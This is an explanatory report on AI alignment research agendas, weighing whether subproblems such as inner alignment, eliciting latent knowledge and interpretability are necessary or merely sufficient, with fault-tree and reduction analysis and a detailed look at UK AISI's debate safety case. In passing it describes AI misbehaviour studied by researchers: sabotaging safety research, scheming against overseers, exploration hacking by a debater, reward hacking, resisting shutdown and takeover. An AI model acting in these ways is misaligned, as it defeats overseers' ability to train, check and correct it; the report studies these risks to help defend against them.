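# Necessary and Merely Sufficient Subproblems in AI Alignment Research

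## What alignment agendas are and why their subproblems are disputed

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests whether advanced systems "reliably follow intended goals". It examines whether leading models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI company. A model that did so could write excellent code and still fail the test, because alignment concerns the goals a system pursues rather than how capable it is.

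Developers choose an objective and a learning algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network scores well; they do not program its behaviour line by line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nobody can therefore simply look up what goal a finished system has learned to pursue. UK AISI describes a fast-growing gap between what AI systems can do and the measures available to keep them safe, and its list of risks includes developers losing control of highly intelligent systems.

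Alignment researchers organise their work into agendas. An agenda is a research programme with a stated safety goal and a set of subproblems whose solutions should together achieve it. The goal includes the intended safety outcome and the systems and conditions the agenda covers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several dozen active agendas, under headings that range from adjusting the outputs of today's models to building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

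One agenda shows how the splitting works. UK AISI's alignment team (2025), in its *Research Agenda*, starts from debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge and the winning strategy is meant to be giving honest and accurate answers. A developer who wants to rely on a system trained this way has to defend four claims:

- training has in fact taught the systems to play the game well;
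- the game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well;
- the system will behave in deployment much as it did in training;
- correct answers most of the time are good enough for safety.

Each claim breaks down into smaller problems, and the team hopes to hand many of these to complexity theorists, game theorists and others who do not yet work on alignment. Much of the appeal of splitting is that people can work in parallel and specialists do not have to understand the whole plan. The splitting can go deep. *How To Choose A Subproblem*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory, describes a typical day's work as gathering facts about special cases of toy models of one approach to the main problem. At that depth, the day's task is connected to the safety of an AI system through a long series of steps of the form "if we could solve this,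 we could solve that", and an error in any step affects everything below it.

### Five subproblems that recur

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes outer alignment as closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intended goal. A company leaves such a gap if it wants to serve its customers well but trains its system to collect high ratings.

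Inner alignment means getting a trained system to pursue the objective used in training. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) define it only for trained models that themselves search for outputs scoring high on some internal objective. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) also gives a looser definition, under which a system is inner aligned if it robustly fulfils the objective it has been given. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek red things instead of doors, and the flaw stays hidden until the doors are blue.

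Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training an AI to report what it believes rather than what a person would expect to hear. ARC's first technical report, published in 2021, was about this problem. A passage from the report, reproduced on the forum page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show. If a plan involves tampering with the cameras, the pictures will look fine even though the model "knows" about the tampering. The problem is how to train the model to report it.

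Ontology identification means finding how an AI's model of the world represents the things people care about. People think in terms of patients, money or diamonds, but a network's internal model may contain no single part that matches any of them. ARC regards ontology identification as closely related to the core difficulty of ELK, which is learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

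Interpretability is the effort to understand what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, rather than only observing its outputs. Full interpretability would be a complete and faithful account of how the network produces its behaviour. Partial interpretability means having tools that answer particular questions about the network's internals without a full account.

Researchers disagree about which of these five anyone has to solve. Alex Turner, for example, has argued against splitting alignment into outer and inner alignment at all. ARC's agenda links several subproblems in a chain, and each raises the same question of whether it has to be solved.

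### Two senses of "required"

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. Suppose an island state admits nobody without a passport, and travellers can get there by ferry or plane. A passport is necessary to enter lawfully but not sufficient, because a traveller also needs transport. A passport and a ferry ticket together are sufficient, but that combination is not necessary, because the traveller could fly instead.

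A traveller who has decided to take the ferry can correctly say that they need a ferry ticket, while someone planning the same trip by air can correctly say that nobody needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* warns of a systematic ambiguity in both terms, and alignment researchers regularly encounter this form of it.

A *route* is a set of subproblems that together suffice for the goal but would not if any were removed. For example, a traveller who needs a passport and either a ferry ticket or a plane ticket has two routes, passport plus ferry ticket and passport plus plane ticket. A subproblem is *required on one route* if a particular agenda needs it, though another route may avoid it. It is *required on every route* if it belongs to every route to the goal, which is the strict sense of "necessary". A *bypass* is a route that reaches the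 goal without solving a given subproblem, so the plane is a bypass around the ferry ticket. In the 1960s, the philosopher J. L. Mackie called a condition like the ferry ticket an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

The two senses require very different evidence. A researcher can show that a subproblem is required on one route by examining a single plan and showing that it fails if the subproblem isn't solved. To show that it is required on every route, the researcher has to rule out every plan that avoids it, including those nobody has thought of yet. One working plan that avoids the subproblem refutes the claim about every route but doesn't affect the claim about one route.

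ELK illustrates the difference. Arb Research's survey of agendas includes Guaranteed-Safe AI, which would have an AI system produce outputs with a quantitative guarantee that they comply with a formal safety specification and a formal model of the world. The reviewers remark that this agenda does not require a solution to ELK but does require one to "ontology". If they are right, ELK is required on some routes but not all, and ontology identification is required on a second route, which is far from showing that every route requires it. Their remark is only suggestive, because they spent about two hours on each entry and say that they are not specialists in most of the material. Guaranteed-Safe AI is also a plan that nobody has carried out, so it gives a reason to doubt that every route requires ELK but does not refute the claim.

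### An argument about trimming the list

One forum exchange between researchers comes close to stating the distinction between necessary and merely sufficient subproblems. The post that started it, *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, describes a hypothetical agenda made of problems A, B and C, whose solutions would together solve alignment. If C is unsolvable, the agenda fails and all the time spent on A was wasted. The post therefore advises researchers not to avoid C merely because A is more pleasant to work on.

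A commenter disagreed, writing that before attacking a frightening C, a researcher should ask whether the problem is solvable in principle, whether there is a way to get most of the value without the hardest part, and whether it takes little effort to check that the easier approaches will work. Their C for alignment was the principal-agent problem, the general difficulty of getting one party to act faithfully on behalf of another. Their A was learning what a model knows about the world from how it turns observations into predictions, and their B was a measure of how far an input lies from the model's training data.

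The post's author found this list strange because C was more or less the whole of alignment, and A and B together did not amount to a solution. The author replied that a proper list is trimmed by removing any item when the others already suffice, until every item left is needed. Without that rule, one could add anything to the list and it would still "solve alignment". The commenter accepted that A, B and C might form one sufficient set but answered that "they may not be the only sufficient set of components", and that someone with solutions to A and B might find a substitute for C.

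The author and the commenter are both right, because they use "required" in different senses. Trimming a list removes unnecessary items, but it can't show that the remaining list is the only way to reach the goal. Suppose a traveller's list contains a passport, a ferry ticket and a plane ticket. Trimming removes whichever ticket the traveller considers first. The remaining ticket is then required for that list to work, even though the traveller could still cross the other way. The author called a well-made list "(locally) minimal", and by including "locally" granted most of the commenter's point.

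They also disagreed about the goal. The post's author believed alignment is all or nothing, so a method that is 90 per cent of a solution leaves an AI roughly 0 per cent aligned. The commenter considered that an open question and expected progress on A and B to help compensate for an imperfect answer to C. People who disagree about whether partial success counts will disagree about which parts are needed, however carefully they trim.

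Barez and colleagues raise the question more formally, listing "When Is Mechanistic Understanding Necessary?" among the open problems of their field. They expect analysis of a network's internal mechanisms to remain indispensable in the near term, but report no agreement on whether better training methods will eventually reduce the need for it. UK AISI's team calls honesty, in at least some domains, "likely to be a necessary condition" for the safety of superintelligent systems. The team adds that honesty would not be sufficient for trusting AI systems to do alignment research, since an honest AI researcher could still be wrong.

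### What a mistake costs

If a field wrongly believes that every route to its goal requires solving a particular subproblem, it may spend years on something harder than the goal itself. This can happen whenever solving the subproblem would achieve more than the goal requires. The principal-agent problem seems to be an example. According to the commenter, a full solution would also solve the problems of management, resource allocation and corruption, so finding one probably requires more than building safe AI does.

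Barez and colleagues describe a "complete understanding" trap in interpretability research. Some critics hold that full mechanistic understanding before deployment is impractical or even counterproductive, and that partial understanding combined with safeguards on behaviour may already be enough for general AI services. Training one current tool, which approximates a network's computations with more readable parts, can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the largest models are far bigger. Money and people devoted to complete understanding are not available for safeguards that might reduce risk sooner. Barez and colleagues make an exception for high-stakes domains, so whether complete understanding is necessary still depends on which systems the goal covers.

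The opposite mistake is to leave a required subproblem undone. A team working on debate could prove that its game rewards correct answers, confirm that its systems play the game well, and still deploy a system that is dangerous because its behaviour changed after training ended. UK AISI's team thinks the field is prone to this mistake because it is hard to tell which problems matter most, so researchers drift towards those that are theoretically attractive or easy to test and neglect other areas "despite their system-level importance".

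The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists thirteen problems that one school of thought considers central and counts the agendas that address each. Twenty-nine address the danger that goals learned in training will generalise wrongly to new situations, and twenty-six address the danger that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. None addresses the possibility that any plan good enough to solve alignment would be too complex for people to verify. The lack of work on this last problem is alarming only if every route to alignment requires solving it. Some route might work without such a plan, and the counts don't show whether one exists.

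A missing part of an agenda is harder to notice than wasted effort, because the agenda can look finished without it, whereas wasted effort eventually shows up as a lack of progress.

Guarding against both takes four steps, in order. First, an analyst states the goal, along with the systems and conditions it covers and the assumptions the agenda makes about how AI systems learn. Second, the analyst writes the agenda as a reduction, an argument showing how solutions to the subproblems produce a solution to the goal. Third, the analyst tests whether solving each subproblem is enough and whether any route to the goal avoids it. This report applies those tests to outer and inner alignment, ontology identification, ARC's chain of subproblems, full interpretability and the claim that all agendas share one hard core. Fourth, the analyst decides what to work on when the tests are inconclusive.

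## First step: state the goal and the assumptions

Two researchers can disagree about whether a subproblem is necessary only because their goals differ. Someone who wants an AI that could run the world unsupervised has to solve more problems than someone who wants an AI that helps with research under supervision. An analyst therefore starts by writing down the goal in enough detail that others could tell whether it had been reached.

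The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, breaks a safety goal into six components:

- the capabilities the AI should have;
- the things it must not do;
- the work its developers want to be able to get out of it;
- how well the safe methods compete with other ways of building a similar system;
- how confident the developers want to be that they have achieved all this;
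- how confident they want to be that the same methods will work on more capable systems.

Each component can add subproblems. Read strictly, Carlsmith's own goal sets no requirements under the last two, because a safe and useful system meets it even if nobody can show why the system is safe. He still thinks verification matters a great deal in practice, and he calls plans that do without it "cross-your-fingers" strategies. A researcher who insists on a proof of safety has set a different goal, and may be right that it requires some way of inspecting the network, even though Carlsmith's goal doesn't.

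### Four goals

The most demanding goal is an AI to which people could safely hand unlimited power. Carlsmith recalls absorbing this standard from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. It rests on a scenario in which the first superintelligent agent (one vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task) takes irrevocable control of the world and steers it towards whatever its goals rank highest. Nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, so the goals have to be exactly right. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong standard, and in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* he also denies that developers need to build AIs they would trust as "dictators-of-the-universe".

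A second goal, often called intent alignment, is an AI that tries to do what its operators want. It concerns the system's motives, so an assistant that books the wrong train because it misread a date still counts as aligned. The AI no longer has to know in advance what is good for people, but it could make a disastrous mistake while trying to help.

People disagree about how much smaller this goal is than the first. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer presumably wants one that fits everything else they would value on reflection. If that is part of their intention, an AI that follows their intentions has to be aimed at their considered values too. A commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* rejects this argument. They want to keep the money in their bank account now, and that preference guides what they do whether or not a good argument could eventually change their mind.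 On this view, an AI can serve people's present intentions without a theory of what they would want after long reflection.

Carlsmith's own goal is the third. He counts the alignment problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, avoided a takeover by them, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and become able to get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. If the builders locked a superintelligence in a box and never consulted it, they would avoid a takeover, but Carlsmith would say they had only "handled" the problem. He does not require the AI to share human values.

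He lists four ways to avoid a bad takeover: avoid situations where AIs can take over, make sure they do not want to, make sure any attempt fails, or, as a last resort, make sure the takeover is benign. A plan that relies on secure controls may therefore need much less success in shaping an AI's motives than one that gives the AI the chance to take over and trusts it to decline.

Carlsmith defines corrigibility as not resisting shutdown or changes to one's values. He expects many successful outcomes to include it, but he can also imagine AIs that would protect themselves from being switched off and have no interest in taking power from anyone. If such AIs are possible, avoiding takeover does not always require corrigibility.

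The fourth, more modest goal is to build an AI trustworthy enough to help with further alignment research. Its developers do not need a method that would keep a superintelligence safe, because they hope the AI will help them find one.

### Can honest answers replace extrapolated volition?

Yudkowsky's term "coherent extrapolated volition" refers roughly to what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI with unlimited power would apparently need to be aimed at something like it. Carlsmith argues that his goal probably does not require aiming an AI this way, and that an AI that answers questions honestly would be enough if people could make other AIs' actions depend on its answers.

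He begins with ordinary life, where hardly anyone knows what other people would value after ideal reflection. A rescuer deciding whether to kill Bob's grandmother while saving her from a fire only has to consider what the actual Bob would say, not what an infinitely wise version of him would say. The main fears about AI also concern harm that the people affected would recognise at once, rather than subtle cases where their values give no clear answer.

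For harder cases, people could question the honest AI before allowing another AI to act. If the other AI proposed a way to cure cancer, they could ask whether the plan would lead to anything they would immediately regret if they knew about it, what they would conclude if ten copies of themselves debated it, or whether there was anything else they would want to know. Carlsmith thinks the answers to all such questions probably contain nearly everything that "values on reflection" could mean. People would still have to choose which of those imagined deliberations to trust, but no AI would need their full values built into it.

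The argument replaces one subproblem with another. Carlsmith accepts that an honest question-answerer could be dangerous or extremely difficult to build, and he compares his version to an ambitious form of ELK. He expects it to be the smaller task because good-enough concepts of honesty and non-manipulation are probably simpler than all of human values. The research organisation LawZero is pursuing something similar in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which aims to train a predictor that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

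Commenters on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* raise several objections. One observes that Carlsmith tries to avoid needing a great philosophical achievement but then proposes a theory of what values are, which would be such an achievement if correct. Another says that a true superintelligence would be in charge even as an adviser, because its advice could transform the person asking.

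The most damaging objection would apply even if the AI were perfectly honest. A commenter argues that everyday norms work because people rarely push one another into radically unfamiliar circumstances, which superintelligent AI could do to everyone. Suppose a new technology would gradually change what people care about. The answer to "would I regret this?" may then depend on whether "I" means the person before or after the change. The honest AI can report both answers, but it cannot say which should count. Carlsmith leaves that choice to people, who would be making it in conditions where their judgement has never been tested.

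This objection is much stronger against the first goal than against the third. People who keep control can postpone choices they do not understand, and they can reject obviously bad plans without settling what they would ultimately value. An AI with irrevocable power would have to get those ultimate values right.

### How costly is agreement on many values?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, tries to measure how hard it would be to align AI with very many values at once. The paper models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. One objective might score how harmless an answer is, and another how honest it is. Each objective has D possible situations, and the agents start with different beliefs about how likely those situations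 are.

The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs. They are aligned when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most a small amount ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi's main results assume that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise. He argues that if alignment is hard for these agents, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

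His most general result is a lower bound. For some choices of objectives and starting beliefs, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Ignoring the constant factor that "on the order of" conceals, take one person and one AI who must agree to within 0.01. Five objectives then need about 130 bits. A thousand need about 27,000 bits, which is little more than three kilobytes. If people want something different in every combination of 50 yes-or-no circumstances, there are about 10¹⁵ objectives and the cost rises to about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits.

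Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. The bound supports this only if the number of separate values, M, is astronomically large, because the bound grows in proportion to M. By this bound alone, encoding a long list of values is tractable.

The number of possible situations causes more trouble. Nayebi proves a second bound for a class of methods in which the agents first settle on shared starting beliefs and no single message changes anyone's mind too sharply. It is

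M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start. Since D can be enormous, agreement can be expensive even when the list of values is short. Agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling, can do worse still. Nayebi constructs a case in which their disagreement is concentrated on something so rare that the number of samples they need grows exponentially with D. He infers that no practical amount of training can rule out reward hacking everywhere in a large space of situations. (Reward hacking means scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.) He recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety.

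*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) presented as its main theorem an upper bound guaranteeing that ideal agents can agree after a number of messages that grows linearly with D. The 2026 version keeps this guarantee but puts the impossibility results first. It also estimates that two realistic agents with shared starting beliefs and one objective might need about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps, far more than there are atoms in the universe. This figure is an upper bound for one particular procedure, so it does not show that every other procedure would be as slow.

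A commenter on Nayebi's own summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, asks whether the bits have to be hard to supply. An AI might already have learned most of human values from its training text, so developers would only have to point to what it had learned. Nayebi replies that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from, because the system had to resolve the same ambiguity during training. The commenter accepts this but notes that the training text contains roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to supply than others. Both points seem right. The theorem counts the bits that have to be communicated but doesn't measure how hard they are to supply.

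Nayebi's own solution is a smaller goal, consisting of five objectives in strict order of priority. Deference to humans and keeping the off switch working come first, and the assigned task comes last. The AI may never trade a higher objective for a lower one. This avoids the problem of a huge M, though a large D is still a difficulty. His bounds are therefore a much stronger objection to the goal of unlimited power than to the other three. They also assume that the agents are willing to cooperate, which is one of the things alignment researchers are trying to ensure.

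### What the worst-case standard adds

Nayebi's lower bounds show that hard cases exist, but they do not estimate how often they occur. ARC also considers the worst case when it evaluates proposed safety methods, requiring each method to work under every plausible assumption about how AI systems learn and generalise. In a procedure called builder-breaker, researchers look for a plausible story in which the method fails, and they reject the method if they find one.

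Theorists have good reasons to be this strict. The systems they worry about most do not exist yet, so nobody can measure how often a method would fail on them. Nayebi gives the same reason for studying alignment theoretically. Working through a possible failure on paper is also much quicker than building a system to see whether it happens.

A capable opponent can also make rare failures common. Carlsmith gives the example of testing a solar cell. The usual tests are good evidence if an ordinary company made the cell, but weaker evidence if a superintelligence designed it to pass them, because the superintelligence could have searched for a flaw that the tests miss.

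However, the worst-case standard can make a subproblem look necessary when it isn't. Suppose an easy safety method works if networks learn in one way but fails if they learn in another, and every method that works in both cases requires solving some subproblem X. The standard rules out the easy method, so X appears necessary. But if networks actually learn in the first way, the easy method would work without solving X.

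Nayebi's summary contains an example of this dependence. Nayebi borrows the names "Adversaria" and "Basinland" from the researcher Geoffrey Irving for two worlds we might be living in. He says that his ranked objectives might be the only solution to corrigibility in Adversaria and one of many in Basinland. The same subproblem could then be required on every route or on only one, depending on which world we live in, and nobody yet knows which it is.

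A careful claim therefore includes its assumption, as in "X is required on every route *that works in the worst case*." X may still deserve a great deal of effort if researchers cannot tell whether the worst case holds and a wrong guess would be fatal. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that safety is impossible without X.

### An AI that can help with the research

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes an "alignment MVP" (from the business term "minimum viable product"), an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. So if people could reach aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also reach it with an alignment MVP's help.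 The reverse may not hold, because people might be able to build an alignment MVP but unable to build an aligned superintelligence without its help.

This makes the helper a sensible intermediate goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the route leads to superintelligence. Carlsmith allows that even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not be enough. A subproblem that isn't necessary for the helper may also need to be solved later. For example, if every route to safe superintelligence requires ontology identification, a human or an AI still has to solve it.

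Carlsmith groups the main obstacles under evaluation, scheming and resources. People must be able to tell good research from bad. They must prevent AIs from secretly undermining the work in pursuit of power, or get good research even from AIs that would like to undermine it. They also need enough time, data and computing power. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and less so about conceptual work, where the main test is to think hard about whether an argument is right. His plan is to automate the checkable research first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. Humans can keep supervising throughout, so the AI helper does not have to be safe when left entirely alone.

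The plan also depends on AI becoming good enough at research before it becomes able to take over. Carlsmith thinks it probably will, because he expects that any AI that could cause a loss of control could also do expert-level alignment research. He notes that such an AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually. He concentrates on cases in which an AI could do the research but people fail to get it to do so safely. This can happen even if the AI is not scheming, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can give feedback.

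### What each goal appears to call for

The table gives a first estimate, which later steps may revise. None of the four goals includes full interpretability by definition. It would be used to check a system, so the case for it depends on how much verification the goal requires and whether other checks would be enough.

| Goal | Subproblems it appears to call for | What it may be able to do without |
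|---|---|---|
| An AI safe to hand unlimited power | Outer alignment with almost the whole of human values; inner alignment that never fails; ontology identification, so that the values refer to the right things in the AI's model of the world | Continuing human control |
| An AI that tries to do what its operators want | Inner alignment, at least in the loose sense; enough outer alignment and ontology identification to give it the aim of doing what they want | A complete account of human values; freedom from honest mistakes |
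| Avoiding takeover while gaining most of the benefits | Motives that rule out takeover, or controls that prevent it; a way to get useful work from the AI; ELK, if the plan relies on an honest question-answerer | Extrapolated volition; possibly corrigibility; proof of safety |
| An AI trustworthy enough to help with alignment research | Ways to evaluate its research; a way to prevent scheming or to get good work despite it | For now, methods that would keep a superintelligence safe |

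## Second step: write the agenda as a reduction

Once the goal is fixed, the analyst writes down how solving the subproblems is supposed to achieve it. Computer scientists call such an argument a reduction. It turns a method for solving one problem into a method for solving another. Suppose someone needs to multiply 7 by 5 but has a machine that can only square numbers. Squaring their sum, 12, gives 144, and squaring 7 and 5 gives 49 and 25. Then (144 − 49 − 25)/2 is 35. This works for any two numbers, so anyone who can square, add, subtract and halve can also multiply.

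Call the goal T, a subproblem S, and a working method for either of them a solver.

- S is *sufficient* for T if any solver for S yields a solver for T.
- S is *required* for T if every solver for T yields a solver for S.

Squaring is sufficient for multiplication, and it is also required, because any machine that multiplies can square a number by multiplying it by itself. Finding a number's factors is sufficient for telling whether it is prime, but it isn't required, because the Miller–Rabin test detects primes without finding any factors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test is efficient, but that nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty. Someone who tries to factor a large number to learn whether it is prime replaces an easy problem with one that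 may be hopeless.

This can happen because a proof that S is sufficient for T shows that S is at least as hard as T, leaving aside the work of turning a solution to S into a solution to T. A proof that S is necessary shows that S is no harder than T. Researchers usually argue only that their subproblems are sufficient, which leaves open how much harder than the goal those subproblems might be.

The conversion in these definitions must be practical, since a reduction that uses the solver for S a trillion trillion times helps no one. The definitions also count any subproblem that people can already solve as required, because they can solve it with or without a solver for T. Calling a subproblem required is therefore informative only if the subproblem is hard.

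Alignment problems are rarely formal enough to prove that a subproblem is necessary or sufficient, but the definitions still set out what an argument has to establish. Showing that Carlsmith's honest question-answerer is sufficient for avoiding takeover requires explaining how people would use its answers to keep other AIs in check. Showing that it is necessary requires arguing that every way of avoiding takeover would also give people the means to build one, which is a much stronger claim.

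### Routes and cut sets

Most agendas have several subproblems, so the analyst draws them as a graph. The goal goes at the top, and arrows lead up to it from the subproblems. Each arrow, or group of arrows, stands for the claim that solving the subproblems below solves the problem above. An AND node requires solving all the subproblems below it, while an OR node requires solving only one. A later section examines ARC's diagram of its own agenda.

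Engineers have analysed similar graphs since the early 1960s, when Bell Labs introduced fault trees to study a ballistic missile. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of a computer with one power supply, one bus (the link between its parts), two processors and three memory units. It keeps running as long as the power supply, the bus, one processor and two memory units work. Such a set of parts is a *minimal path set*, meaning that it is enough to keep the machine running and every part in it is needed. A *minimal cut set* is a set of failures that is enough to stop the machine, but would not be if any one of them were removed. While the computer is in use, failure of the bus is one minimal cut set, and failure of both processors is another.

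Fault trees model failure, so anyone who uses the method for an agenda has to swap the AND and OR nodes. The computer needs the bus *and* the power supply, so it fails if the bus *or* the power supply fails. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that any algorithm for finding minimal cut sets will find minimal path sets if it runs on the swapped tree.

For an agenda, the minimal path sets are the routes, and the minimal cut sets are the smallest sets of subproblems whose failure blocks every route. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes a minimal cut set with one member as a single point of failure. A subproblem is a single point of failure if and only if every route requires it, because its failure blocks exactly the routes that require it.

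Suppose the traveller to the island needs a passport (A) and can go by ferry, which takes a ferry ticket (B), or by air, which takes a plane ticket (C) and a lift to the airport (D). The goal is then

A and (B or (C and D)),

and the routes are {A, B} and {A, C, D}. Losing the passport blocks both. A traveller who still has the passport is stuck only if the ferry ticket is missing and so is either the plane ticket or the lift. The minimal cut sets are therefore {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}, and only A is required on every route.

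Now suppose the island's government starts sending a boat for invited guests and waives the passport rule for them. An invitation (E) is then a route by itself. Blocking every route requires blocking E too, so the minimal cut sets become {A, E}, {B, C, E} and {B, D, E}. None has a single member, so nothing is required on every route. A traveller without an invitation still needs a passport.

Bad news has the opposite effect. If we learn that the ferry goes to a different island, and nobody has thought of invitations yet, {A, C, D} is the only route left, so all three of its members are required.

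| What the analyst knows | Routes | Minimal cut sets | Required on every route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry and plane | {A, B}, {A, C, D} | {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} | A |
| An invitation also works | {A, B}, {A, C, D}, {E} | {A, E}, {B, C, E}, {B, D, E} | Nothing |
| No invitations, and the ferry goes elsewhere | {A, C, D} | {A}, {C}, {D} | A, C, D |

The list of required subproblems may shrink when someone discovers a route and may grow when a route is lost, but never the reverse. A graph contains only the routes that somebody has thought of, so a subproblem that lies on all of them is required on every *known* route, but E may be missing from the graph.

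The drawing can also make an agenda look safer than it is. In the original example, the ferry and the plane back each other up, but one storm could stop both. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and Ruijters and Stoelinga note that no algorithm can find one from the tree alone, because the cause isn't in it. Experts have to go looking. Two alignment agendas might look independent in the same way although both depend on human judges whom a clever AI cannot fool. Once the analyst adds good judges to the graph as a subproblem of their own, the shared weakness becomes visible. (The nodes here are either solved or unsolved. Probabilities come in at the last step, when the analyst decides what to work on.)

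### An AND node: the safety case for debate

The four claims behind UK AISI's debate agenda come from a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside an offline data centre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The goal is for the agent not to cause unacceptable outcomes, for example by faking results. More exactly, the *training claim* is that the agent has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by playing differently. The *incentive claim* is that in any such equilibrium the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time. The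 *deployment claim* is that further training during use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit, and the *tolerance claim* is that an agent with that error rate cannot do unacceptable damage in this setting.

The four claims form an AND node because each covers a gap left by the one before it. If training ended short of equilibrium, the incentive claim would not apply to the system the developers have. If the game rewarded persuasive falsehoods, training the agent to play it well would make matters worse. A low error rate in training is not enough if the rate rises afterwards, and even a steady low rate is too high if one bad action could be catastrophic.

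Buhl and colleagues call the split a "deductive decomposition", meaning that the four claims together logically imply the conclusion. They say they also use the label where the implication would hold only after some rewording. Where they cannot claim even that, they add a side-claim explaining why the parts are adequate. For instance, they divide the possible disasters into research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre, and add the side-claim that they have found all the relevant dangers. A side-claim is as much a part of the AND node as any other claim, but it is easy to neglect because it doesn't look like a research problem.

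*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for AI, gives a reason to worry about this safety case. It argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term from safety-critical industries but not enough of the practice, in which engineers use the safety case to track hazards throughout a system's life. A list of hazards that looks complete at deployment may become incomplete later.

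The safety case has OR nodes too. The training claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for ruling this out, and one that worked would be enough, so none of the six is required. In one, the developers freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that debater probably wasn't holding back. In another, they sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward better exploration could bring.

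Even so, Buhl and colleagues "strongly expect that novel whitebox techniques will be necessary", meaning techniques that examine a model's internals. On the graph, they are predicting that every branch without such techniques will fail. Neither of these two ideas obviously depends on examining internals, and they don't show that either must fail. They may well be right, but they haven't yet shown that interpretability is required, even on the debate route.

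The whole safety case is also only one branch of a larger graph. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining it with independent arguments based on a system's behaviour or its internals. The debate route requires their four claims, but nothing in the paper suggests that every route does.

### What remains unproved in the debate case

Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking, which they call a major gap. Their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching a global equilibrium is "mostly a hunch", so they leave the box for evidence blank. Their argument covers only settings where a few bad actions do little damage, which probably excludes the most dangerous systems. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

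Theorists have since made the most progress on the incentive claim. The main threat to it is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and learn that the number is not prime, so the statement about at least one interval must be false. But to point to a false one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which may be intractable.

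Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, spares the honest debater this task. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true, and Alice then picks one where she thinks his estimate is wrong. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only a tenth. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

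Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing effort comparable to hers. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she can answer all the subquestions and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the verdict with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, if a conclusion needs the support of a majority of studies and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4. If the majority depended on a single study, ρ would be far larger, and Alice could lose even though she was right.

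Whether stability belongs in the AND node therefore depends on the goal. A developer needs it to get useful answers to delicate questions, but not to avoid being misled, because the protocol rejects true but delicate arguments along with the false ones.

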